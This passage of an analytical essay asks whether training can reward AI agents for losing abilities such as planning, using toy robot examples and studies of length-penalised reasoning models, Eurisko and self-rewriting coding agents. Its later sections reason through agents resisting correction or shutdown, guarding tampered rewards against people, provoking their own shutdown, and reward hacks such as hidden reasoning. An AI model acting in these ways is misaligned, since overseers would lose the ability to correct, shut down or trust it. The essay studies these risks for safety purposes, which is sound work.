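One reply is that a training algorithm need not be limited to small changes in what the agent already does. A stronger algorithm could use a model of the world to predict which untried policies would earn more reward, then test the most promising ones. It could also train many copies of the agent and test removing the planner in a few of them. The more widely an algorithm searches among policies, the less an agent's existing habits prevent the loss of its planner. Common training methods search much more locally, so the objection has some force against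 sudden deletions.

This objection applies much less to gradual loss. Suppose the warehouse robot plans on 90 per cent of its steps and follows its original rule on the rest. If planning gives a reward of 0.7 and the rule gives 0.8, the robot's average reward is 0.71, which would rise to 0.72 if it planned on only 80 per cent of its steps. Because the robot already uses both behaviours, training can compare them and gradually shift it towards the rule. A penalty on the length of a language model's reasoning can act in the same way.

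This first stage leads only to disuse. While the robot still plans often, damage to the planner would produce bad routes and lower the robot's reward, so training tends to keep the planner in working order. Once the robot hardly ever plans, that protection disappears. Learning new routes may overwrite the planner's parameters, or a penalty on large parameters may shrink them. If the penalty removes 0.01 per cent of an unused parameter at every training step, the parameter falls to a tenth of its original size in about 23,000 steps.

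The same kind of penalty preserved in-context learning in the 2023 experiments, because the general method needed smaller parameters than memorising the labels did. A penalty on parameters can therefore preserve a general mechanism that the network still uses and erase one that it no longer uses.

Training may not restore a planner as easily as it removed it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a search procedure may bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place, so a training process that makes only small improvements may never assemble it. If the shelves start moving again after the planner has gone, the first few fragments of a new one bring the robot no extra reward. Training that removed the planner through a long series of small gains would have to continue through a period with no gains to rebuild it.

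## Evidence from language models and programs that edit themselves

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This works as a kind of planning, because the model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers usually reward these models for correct answers, and some also reward them for keeping the reasoning short. Results from this training show whether reward in current systems ever rises because a model has lost an ability.

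The experiments of 2025 and 2026 produced many capability losses that were side effects and did not affect reward, and several that were accidents and lowered it. There is apparently no clear case of rewarded capability loss, in which the model would have earned less if it had kept the ability, though training that rewards short reasoning comes closest.

### Rewards for short reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained Llama3.1-8B and two other language models on maths problems using GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. When the reward depended only on correctness, Llama's answers on five test sets averaged 697 tokens (words or parts of words), and 15.9 per cent were right. When a reward that depended on length was added, the answers averaged nine tokens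 and 9.5 per cent were right. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 31.3 to 25.8 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among four options.

When Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same kind of reward, its answers became much shorter while its reward kept rising. They concluded that the training had impaired the model's ability to reason logically and left it reciting memorised answers. In their example, a model trained only for correctness wrote a full derivation for an inequality, while the model with the length reward wrote only the correct answer. The second model had clearly stopped writing out its reasoning, but it may still have been able to reason. Keeping that ability would not have reduced its reward, which depends only on what the model writes.

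The same experiments also tested a length reward from the Kimi 1.5 model, under which guessing can earn more than reasoning. At full weight, it adds 0.5 to the score of the shortest answer in a group if that answer is correct, and subtracts 0.5 from the longest answer whether it is correct or not. Suppose a model can either guess at once, with a 5 per cent chance of being right, or reason and write the longest answer in the group, with a chance p of being right. Guessing earns 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 on average, and reasoning earns p − 0.5. Reasoning therefore earns more only on questions where it succeeds more than 57.5 per cent of the time. Under this reward, Llama wrote about 98 tokens per answer, with an accuracy of 13.3 per cent.

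Other length rewards can cause a collapse in accuracy that lowers the model's own reward. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems that it could solve in two to six of eight attempts. A wrong answer earned 0. A correct answer earned between 0.8 and 1, depending on its length relative to the other correct answers in its group. The table compares the original model with the model after its accuracy collapsed.

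| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95.4% | 94.6% | 2,370 | 250 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.6% | 53.8% | 8,741 | 732 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 93.4% | 86.0% | 5,577 | 507 |
| AMC 2023 (harder competition) | 91.3% | 75.9% | 9,452 | 874 |
| AIME 2024 (hardest competition) | 74.1% | 32.1% | 15,326 | 2,037 |

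The model's average accuracy began to decline after about 40 training steps, though a developer who tested only school arithmetic would hardly have noticed. Before then, its answers had shrunk to little more than half their original length with no change in average accuracy.

Under this formula, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of about 0.9, whether the average is 15,000 tokens or 2,000. Shortening every answer equally therefore doesn't increase the total reward, and any loss of accuracy reduces it. Training still shortens the answers because each update reinforces those that are shorter than average. The collapse is a side effect of the training method, and a model that had kept its accuracy would have received more reward.

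*Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes a similar failure in a model that reasons in internal steps instead of words. The length penalty applied only to correct answers and averaged zero across each group of answers, so the model could raise a group's total reward only by becoming more accurate. The penalty could still make the model less accurate by shortening its reasoning.

Shorter reasoning is not always worse. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length across three models and six maths and coding tests, and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. Some models also improved on subjects outside their training. After *ExpThink* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason more briefly about maths, its accuracy on GPQA's hardest questions rose from 16.0 to 25.4 per cent. *SmartThinker* (2026)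 reports shorter answers and higher accuracy on four tests of general knowledge, maths and coding. Some of these gains may occur simply because a model that gives shorter answers is less likely to reach its length limit before it finishes.

Two further results suggest that models can stop reasoning without losing the ability to do so. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), models trained with a length penalty skipped their thinking stage on some questions but kept it for difficult ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained for brevity for about 20 steps, then for accuracy alone for about 90. It ended slightly more accurate than it began, with somewhat shorter answers. But its accuracy had stayed stable during the first stage, so this doesn't show that a model reduced to nine tokens per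 answer would recover as easily.

A model can also lose the habit of choosing whether to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each answer by selecting a reasoning mode. If one mode earns slightly more reward, the model samples it more often, training reinforces it, and the other modes disappear. This happened with two modes on Countdown, a number puzzle whose problems are all about equally hard, so choosing between short and long reasoning didn't improve accuracy. On maths problems of varied difficulty, and with extra measures to stop modes from disappearing, the model kept using three modes. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.2 per cent, compared with 79.6 for the original model, and its answers were 41 per cent shorter.

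### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Researchers measure this range with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after training that rewarded answers a program could check. In maths, coding and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce all of the trained models' solutions.

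Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10 per cent of attempts, and training raises its success rate on the first to 60 per cent but lowers its rate on the second to zero. The average score for a single attempt rises from 0.10 to 0.30. But with 100 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one. Losing the second problem did not contribute to the higher score, because a model that still solved it on 10 per cent of attempts would average 0.35.

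The average reward barely falls when the model gets worse at problems that it rarely solved. If the success rate on a problem falls from 1 per cent to zero, the average reward for that problem falls by only 0.01, even though the original model had a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, found that many reported reversals are less certain than they look. Yang re-tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one did significantly better than its original with few attempts and significantly worse with many, and this result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Low limits also distort the comparison because original models tend to write longer answers. At 8,000 tokens, one original model reached the limit on 30.6 per cent of its answers,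 compared with 12.2 per cent for a trained version.

On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original at some point between 11 and 63 attempts, but two with 7 billion parameters did not. The whole deficit came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems the original could solve on which a trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, the original small model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while one of the trained models solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second.

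Yang also gave the trained models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from, and they still failed on most of the lost problems. This makes it less likely that the models still had the ability but weren't using it, though briefly retraining them would be a stronger test.

Training can easily miss such a loss. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8 per cent chance of including a success. When all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the GRPO update, but updates from other problems still change the model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this explanation with the finding that training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the original model's, while training on easier ones could lower it. *When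 RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead emphasises that training may commit to a wrong answer from too few samples.

Researchers also disagree about how much new ability this training creates. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which a model trained on simple sub-tasks combines them into reasoning that the original model could not produce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. Both effects can occur in the same model, so a higher total score doesn't prove that the model has kept every earlier ability.

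Even pass@k can miss a loss of variety, because it doesn't distinguish a model with one way of solving a problem from a model with ten. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school arithmetic problems with a reward for correct answers. Its first-try success on new school problems rose by about five percentage points. They compared it with versions fine-tuned on the model's own shortest correct answers. The rewarded model's correct solutions were less varied, with about 15 per cent fewer distinct three-word sequences for the same amount of text, but pass@32 did not detectably differ. On hard competition problems, which none of the models had trained on, the rewarded model did no better than the original, and the fine-tuned versions did about three points worse than the original with up to four attempts.

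### Forgetting after narrow training

Narrow training can also damage skills unrelated to the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They tested Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and taught the new task at least as well. They attributed this advantage to training on the model's own answers, which can strengthen behaviour the model already shows instead of replacing it.

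In *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on established tests of other skills. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less. The researchers could predict the amount of forgetting from how far training had shifted the model's output probabilities.

Because the models did the new task equally well, the extra forgetting under supervised fine-tuning was a side effect. Some of the remaining forgetting might be rewarded. Among the models with the best combinations of old and new skills, those that did better on the new task had forgotten more, as one would expect if the skills competed for space. But a better training method might preserve both.

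*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines how Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changes internally when it learns to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster but did more damage to the internal circuits behind earlier skills. If training stops early, the more damaged model may therefore score higher on the new task, even if the damage contributes nothing to that score.

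Reinforcement learning may not have the same advantage on rare solutions within the subject being taught. When Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on maths, models trained with four versions of GRPO fell behind the original at about 200 attempts per problem, while supervised fine-tuning kept the model ahead of the original up to 4,096 attempts. This may be because imitation can introduce solutions from outside the model, as Yue and colleagues found when models learned from a stronger teacher.

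### Eurisko's rule against its own rules

Eurisko, a discovery program that rewrote its own heuristics, once came close to deleting much of what it had learned. Lenat (1983) reports in *EURISKO* that during an "ill-advised experiment" the program produced a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. Because the rule was itself machine-made, it also applied to itself, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

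Richard Forsyth's later account, which Ralph Kenyon quotes on a web page, adds two details that are not in Lenat's paper. It says the rule was the first one removed. It also gives Eurisko a motive, saying the program had noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own.

The deletion would probably have made Eurisko worse at its tasks. One of its own heuristics recommended nearly extreme values for fleet designs in a war game, such as almost the maximum number of ships. This heuristic helped Eurisko win a national tournament in 1981, and remained useful in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes another useful heuristic produced by self-editing. Eurisko had a heuristic that recommended making narrower versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes slow. It applied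 this heuristic to itself and obtained a more specialised one.

Another of Eurisko's rules, which resembles the argument for replacing a planner with stored responses, was to replace a slower function with a faster one wherever the faster one would often do. Eurisko applied this rule to two functions in Lisp, its programming language. It replaced EQUAL, which checks whether two structures have the same contents, with the faster EQ, which generally checks only whether they are the same object in memory. Lenat reports that most of the resulting edits were bugs, though a few improved the program. The successful edits saved time by removing generality that the code didn't need, but each changed only a small part of the program and left its ability to search unchanged.

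Other edits only did damage. Lenat had represented Eurisko's control code in a form that the program could change, but its changes to that code "always resulted in bugs". One of Eurisko's first heuristics, by contrast, reached a worth of 999, close to the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. This was reward hacking, but it did not remove any of Eurisko's abilities.

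Lenat's judgement, as well as reward, determined which changes Eurisko kept. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he read through the results, removed heuristics that seemed invalid and gave extra credit to good ones. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the tournament victory.

### Agents that test their own rewrites

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's machine requires. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), it starts with one coding agent, made of program code around a language model with frozen parameters. The agent changes its own code to produce a new agent. The system scores the new agent on a set of programming tasks and keeps an archive of agents from which later versions can descend. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to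 50 per cent with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Because the model's parameters are frozen, the machine can't lose the abilities stored in them. It could still remove a tool or a planning step from the surrounding code. If that step wasted time on the test problems, removing it might raise the score but leave the agent worse at other work. Selecting agents by their coding scores partly protects the ability to self-improve, because rewriting an agent is a coding task.

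Later systems choose their changes differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, so an agent with modest scores can be worth keeping if it leads to better ones. Selection then reflects some of the agent's option value, but only for the tasks used to score its descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from several tasks at once or from an agent in another line of descent. AIDE², another self-rewriting system, keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation, which could detect the loss of an ability if the hidden tasks require it.

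*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) tests directly for lost abilities in language-model agents that update their workflows, their skills and tools, their memories or the model itself. In all four cases, learning new tasks often made the agents worse at tasks they had already mastered, and measures to protect earlier abilities greatly reduced these losses. If the agents can learn the new tasks equally well with this protection, the losses were side effects rather than the source of their higher scores.

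### Which losses raised reward

The table classifies each loss by comparing the system with one that made the same gains but kept the ability. Several entries are inferred from the reward formula because the experiments did not include that comparison.

| What declined | Effect of the loss on reward |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning in the models of Wang, Li and colleagues | Unclear: reward rose with brevity, but the ability may remain |
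| Accuracy on hard maths in the model of Dai and colleagues | Lowers it |
| Accuracy in the model of *Learning When to Stop* | Lowers it |
| Choice of reasoning mode on Countdown, in Kassenaar and colleagues | Probably none: the choice did not improve accuracy |
| Rarely solved problems in Yang's small models | None directly: the test problems were new |
| Variety of correct solutions in Rath and colleagues | Unclear: a narrower range may be more reliable |
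| Earlier skills after narrow training | Mostly none, with a possible trade-off among the best models |
| Earlier skills in self-updating agents | Probably none |
| Eurisko's machine-made heuristics, if the deletion had continued | Would probably lower it |
| Eurisko's control code | Lowers it, because the edits caused bugs |

An experiment on length penalties could look for the missing case, in which reward favours losing the ability to reason at length. Researchers could compare a model that had collapsed to very short answers with a copy that gives equally short answers but can still reason at length when it receives a password. Both would have the same number of parameters and continue training under the same length reward. If the copy could never match the first model's reward without losing its ability, then keeping the ability would lower reward. Brief retraining without the length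 reward would then show whether the first model had lost the ability or only stopped using it.

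## Designing agents that keep the capabilities they are valued for

Suppose the warehouse owner expects to give the robot other work next year but doesn't know what. The owner wants the robot to keep its planner until then, but the current task may reward losing it. A designer can protect the planner by making one of the argument's premises false, but each method designers have tried or proposed has weaknesses.

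### Varied and changing tasks

If the work requires planning, deleting the planner no longer gives an agent the highest return. Suppose the shelves never move and the planner's upkeep is 0.05 per step. The robot's expected return is 8.00 if it deletes the planner and 7.50 if it keeps it idle. If the owner moves the shelves with a 1 per cent chance at each step, the expected return is 7.34 with deletion and 7.46 with an idle planner, so the robot does better to keep it. The robot can still plan, but its expected return is 0.54 lower than the original 8.00, a reduction of about 7 per cent that the owner accepts to preserve this ability.

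Developers of language models already mix training tasks for a similar reason. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning on agent tasks alone can damage a model's reasoning and general knowledge, and that training on one domain after another erodes earlier gains. The developers therefore mixed reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in every stage, giving more weight to reasoning and general tasks at first and to coding and agent tasks later. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports steady gains from a similar mixture, without a severe loss in any area. Mixing tasks protects an ability whether losing it would have raised reward or merely been a side effect, so these results don't show which kind of loss the developers prevented.

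Training on varied tasks can reduce performance on individual ones, though researchers disagree about how much. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference between domains, and some benefit when several of them required reasoning. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found that a model trained on four domains together fell well short of what separate training could achieve, and the gap varied greatly by domain. In *RM-OPD* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, adding coding and safety to the maths training reduced maths accuracy by 2.96 points, to below that of a model trained only on maths. With the paper's own method, in which one model learns from separate specialists, adding safety reduced maths accuracy by only 0.97 points.

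Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, saw the same trade-off in a coding agent that rewrites itself. A version that evolved mainly on Python tasks was slightly better at Python, but worse at other languages, than a version that evolved on all of them. The Python version was still much better at the other languages than the original agent.

A large but fixed set of tasks may only delay the loss, since an agent can eventually memorise it, as happened with the handwritten characters. Designers can make memorising harder by changing the tasks or tests during training. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. The objective stays fixed within each period but can change between periods, and the resulting coding agents did better than an earlier system's on two benchmarks. But designers can only include tasks that they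 or their evaluators can come up with. If they move the shelves during training, reward favours keeping the robot's route planner, but the robot still isn't prepared to deal with visitors.

### A bonus for unused capability

A designer can also reward the robot for having a planner that it isn't using. If the robot gets a bonus b at every step for as long as it has the planner, this adds 10b to its return at a discount factor of 0.9. With an upkeep of u and a chance q that the shelves move, keeping the planner idle is better than deleting it if

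b > (u − 6.3q) / (1 + 9q)

The numerator is the upkeep minus the planner's option value per step. With an upkeep of 0.05 and a 0.5 per cent chance that the shelves move, the bonus must exceed about 0.018. If the shelves never move, the planner has no option value on this task, and the bonus must exceed the full upkeep of 0.05. An owner who doesn't know how often the shelves will move can therefore set the bonus slightly above the upkeep.

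Rewarding the robot for keeping the planner reduces the task return from 7.66 to 7.48, or by 2.3 per cent. Rewarding it for using the planner would reduce the task return further, to 7.00, because the bonus would have to be above 0.066 per step and the robot would then plan on every trip.

The owner must also check that the planner works, or the robot could earn the bonus with an empty file with the right name. Suppose the owner randomly replaces 1 per cent of trips with a test on an unfamiliar layout, which only a robot that can plan will pass. The reward for passing must then be above 1.8, and the robot's return from ordinary work falls to 7.40. The tests account for 0.08 of the total loss of 0.26.

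However, the robot can pass the tests without a planner if the owner always uses the same 20 layouts. If storing the answer to each layout reduces reward by 0.001 per step, storing all 20 reduces it by 0.02 per step. That is less than the planner's upkeep, so the robot gets more reward by memorising the answers and deleting the planner. Using new layouts prevents this, but an agent that can recognise a test might still behave differently during it.

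A test may also measure the wrong ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better is also better at rewriting itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that this assumption doesn't extend to other tasks, since an agent that learns to write better poetry may be no better at changing its own code. They built a system that can also rewrite the part of itself that proposes improvements. After this part developed on paper reviewing and robotics, it was still effective at producing agents that grade Olympiad maths. The agents' skill at the earlier tasks contributed almost nothing to this result, so a test of that skill alone could have missed the system's ability to improve.

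*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which an earlier and a later version of the improving program start from the same material. The result can depend on the conditions. In a system called STOP, the self-improved version helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In another comparison, a program the system had discovered scored 0.780 and one designed by people scored 0.782, too close to show which was better.

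*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* recommends measuring benefits over an agent's whole working life, within a fixed budget, instead of relying on a single score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes a step towards this by judging agents on their descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that a perfect measure of this kind would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. In practice, designers can only estimate this measure from the tasks they have.

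### Judging changes by present goals

An agent can gain from losing its planner when it is rewarded for the change itself. A designer can remove this gain by making the reward depend only on the agent's work. If the agent also foresees how its successor will behave and judges that behaviour by its present goals, the 2016 theorem applies and the agent makes only changes that are safe by those goals. Everitt and colleagues considered penalising all self-modification but thought it unnecessary. Some changes are useful, such as those that save computing time without altering behaviour, and it may be hard to write a penalty that allows only these.

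This remedy does not remove the need for upkeep. The owner could stop deducting upkeep from the reward, but someone would still have to pay for it, and a robot in an unchanging warehouse would still have no reason to protect its planner from a careless edit.

The designer also can't easily combine this remedy with a capability bonus, because the bonus rewards the robot for what it is. This violates modification-independence, so the theorem no longer applies.

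### A planner out of reach

If neither the agent nor its training can alter the planner, the agent cannot lose it. The Darwin Gödel Machine protects its language model this way, by freezing the model's parameters. In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also prevented changes to the rules for evaluating agents and choosing which ones to develop further, but the rest of the program could change.

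Designers can still upgrade a part that the agent can't modify. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the agent's language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of a set of real software problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent's changes to its own code remained useful with a model it had never run on.

But a locked planner doesn't help if the agent stops using it. For example, the robot's other software could stop sending maps to the planner. The planner could also be physically damaged, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and breaks its computer. A locked planner also can't learn from experience, so the owner has to update it. In a network like the Sokoban player, where planning may be spread across the parameters, the designer might have to freeze the whole network to protect the planning.

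### Quick responses with the planner kept

An agent can save time without giving up its planner if it uses stored responses for familiar problems and plans only for difficult ones. Designers have tried this with language models that can either reason at length or answer at once. This approach removes the time advantage that an agent without a planner has over one that always plans, but the planner still needs upkeep.

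Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Learning When to Think*, trained models to choose between reasoning and answering at once. A correct answer earned 1 with reasoning and 2 without it, while a wrong answer earned 0 with reasoning and −1 without it. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time when it reasons and 70 per cent when it doesn't. Reasoning then earns 0.9 on average and answering at once earns 1.1, so the reward favours the less accurate mode. Tu and colleagues warn that a model may collapse early in training into always or never reasoning.

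To prevent this, they reduced the reward for whichever mode had become too common. With their typical settings, if 80 per cent of the answers in a batch skip reasoning, a correct answer without reasoning receives a reward of only 0.8 and a wrong one −1.6. Answers with reasoning then receive more reward, so training makes them more common again. They used this balancing only in the first of three stages. The second stage allowed longer answers, and the third rewarded shorter correct ones. The table gives the average accuracy on five maths tests.

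| Model | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.6% | 45.6% | 51.4% | 51.7% | 52% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 56.7% | 50.8% | 57.3% | 55.7% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.4% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 41% |

Accuracy fell in the first stage, possibly in part because the limit on answer length was tightest then, but it recovered in the second. The final models wrote much less and lost at most one point of accuracy.

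Models can also hack this kind of reward. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can start its answer with the marker for skipping reasoning, then reason anyway and collect the higher reward. On a hard competition test, Tu and colleagues' first-stage model averaged 10,845 tokens when it was supposedly not reasoning and 11,976 when it was. The hack preserves the ability to reason but wastes the time that quick answers were meant to save.

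Gan and colleagues addressed this by setting a separate length limit on quick answers for each question. The limit was twice the average length of the solutions the model writes out after it has finished reasoning, and they gave any longer answer a reward of −2. On every test, fewer than 10 per cent of the supposedly quick answers then contained hidden reasoning, and the models used about half as many tokens as before.

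*AdaptThink* (2025) describes a method that protects reasoning more directly. It favours quick answers only while the model stays as accurate as a frozen copy of the original model. Throughout training, the model also practises both answering quickly and reasoning first, which helps prevent the decay that can follow disuse. However, the accuracy check covers only the training questions, so an ability that none of them requires could still fade.

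### Saved versions

A designer can also keep old versions of the agent and restore one if an ability disappears. This doesn't remove the incentive to delete the planner, but it makes the loss easier to reverse. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits an agent to its archive only if the agent runs and can still edit code. Every agent in the archive has some chance of producing the next version, so a bad change doesn't end the search. Twice in the best agent's lineage, a version scored worse than its parent but later led to one better than any before it. A system that always built on its latest working version did worse.

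The rule for restoring an earlier version has to detect gradual losses. Suppose the owner restores the previous version whenever a change reduces a capability score by more than 2 per cent. Ten successive reductions of 1.9 per cent would never trigger the rule, but together they would reduce the score by 17 per cent. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would detect the loss, provided the test covers the affected ability.

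A backup that takes little effort also makes deletion more attractive, as in the earlier example of reinstalling the planner. The owner may be fine with this, as long as the backup works and someone notices in time that the robot needs it.

### The conflict with correction and shutdown

An agent that earns more by keeping an ability also has an incentive to stop people from removing it. Suppose the warehouse owner sets the bonus at 0.05 per step, and the shelves still have a 0.5 per cent chance of moving. The robot can then expect 7.98 with its planner and 7.66 without it, so it would give up as much as 0.32 to prevent the owner from removing the planner. The owner could eliminate this incentive by lowering the bonus to just under 0.018, which would make the robot indifferent, but then a slight rise in upkeep would lead it to delete the planner itself.

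The same conflict applies to goals. An agent that judges every change by its present goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in those goals. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people make such corrections. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of the realistic agent, the type their theorem shows to be safe from self-inflicted damage.

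*The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents will sacrifice more. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that earns a reward of 0.7 per step loses 7 in total discounted reward if it is shut down. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 70. Patience also makes an idle planner more valuable, so a designer who relies on patience to protect the planner also makes the agent harder to shut down.

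The ability to plan also makes an agent better at resisting its developers. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* argues that a powerful agent that wants to do something its developers would object to will foresee that they might shut it down, and will plan around them. A robot that can only follow the main aisle could not make such a plan.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents mostly don't aim at reward. If he is right, an agent trained with a capability bonus might not aim to stay capable. But the bonus would still favour habits that kept its abilities intact, and some of those habits might also make the agent harder to retrain.

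The conflict is smallest when people protect the planner. A robot with its planner on a read-only chip doesn't need a bonus for keeping it. The robot may still want the planner for its present work, but its reward gives it no extra reason to object if the owner removes the chip. Backups that only the owner controls have the same effect.

### The safety-valve argument

Some writers have concluded instead that it may be safer to let an agent disable itself. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed a "Lebowski theorem", which holds that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task that is harder than hacking its own reward. If so, a system that learned to tamper with its reward might not become any more intelligent, because doing so would bring it no more reward. Research that closes off the easy ways to tamper could then make AI more dangerous, because systems would have to become more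 capable before they found another way.

One objection is that such an agent would first protect its reward from interference. Suppose tampering gives it the maximum reward of 1 per step, but at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that people discover the tampering and end the reward permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, tampering is worth 6.9 if the agent leaves this risk in place and 10 if it eliminates it, so it would sacrifice up to 3.1 to stop people from interfering. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are 16.8 and 100, and it would sacrifice up to 83.2. The valve therefore works best for agents that give little weight to future reward.

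Defenders of the argument reply that the agent could more easily change its own beliefs so that it felt certain of its reward without securing anything. But an agent that judged this change by its present beliefs would see that people could still cut off its reward. An agent that doesn't understand its own hardware might make the change by accident, though nobody could rely on that for safety.

Before disabling itself, the agent could also build a second system that would keep protecting its reward signal afterwards. If an agent only disabled itself, its developers would probably fix the flaw and try again. At best, the valve gives them a warning before they build a version that doesn't fail so easily.

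### AI that seeks its own shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately designing AI systems to disable themselves. They would give an AI the single final goal of being shut down and put obstacles in its way. For example, developers might lock the shutdown button in a safe and open it once the AI has done enough useful work. If the AI learns to hack in the meantime, it will use this ability to open the safe and turn itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

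Goldstein and Robinson also expect the goal of shutting down to be easier to specify than human flourishing, because developers can reward an AI during training whenever it presses its shutdown button. This goal also gives the AI less reason to take extreme precautions, because it can't do anything more once it has shut down. By contrast, an AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on making and checking them indefinitely.

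Training could still produce the wrong goal. The AI might come to care about pressing the button, and disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal into the rewards instead, by making them all negative, like those of the suicidal agent that Martin and colleagues analysed.

The AI might also misbehave so that people shut it down sooner. Suppose shutdown is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner will shut the AI down after 20 steps of honest work. Honest work is then worth 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, while provoking a shutdown after five steps is worth 0.59. Goldstein and Robinson propose a slow shutdown, which leaves a misbehaving AI running with too little computing power to do harm. If this delayed the final shutdown by 30 steps, misbehaviour would be worth only about 0.025. The developers would need to notice the misbehaviour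 and still be able to cut the AI's computing power.

As with the safety valve, the AI might try to secure its goal first. If it feared that it would get only one attempt at shutting down, it might disempower people before trying. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be riskier for the AI than simply trying to shut down, since people would fight back, and that people who saw it happening could just let the AI shut down. This reply is convincing if shutdown is easy, but the proposal depends on making shutdown difficult until the AI has done its work.

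Finally, the AI might build successors that don't have the goal of shutting down. An AI that has to produce paperclips before its owner will turn it off could create other systems to help, and these could be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to give its successors the same shutdown goal, because it would face the same risk of losing control of them as human designers do. But an AI whose only goal is its own shutdown needs to control its successors only until it has been turned off. It is also unclear what shutdown means for a system that runs as many copies, or which modified copies would count as the same AI.

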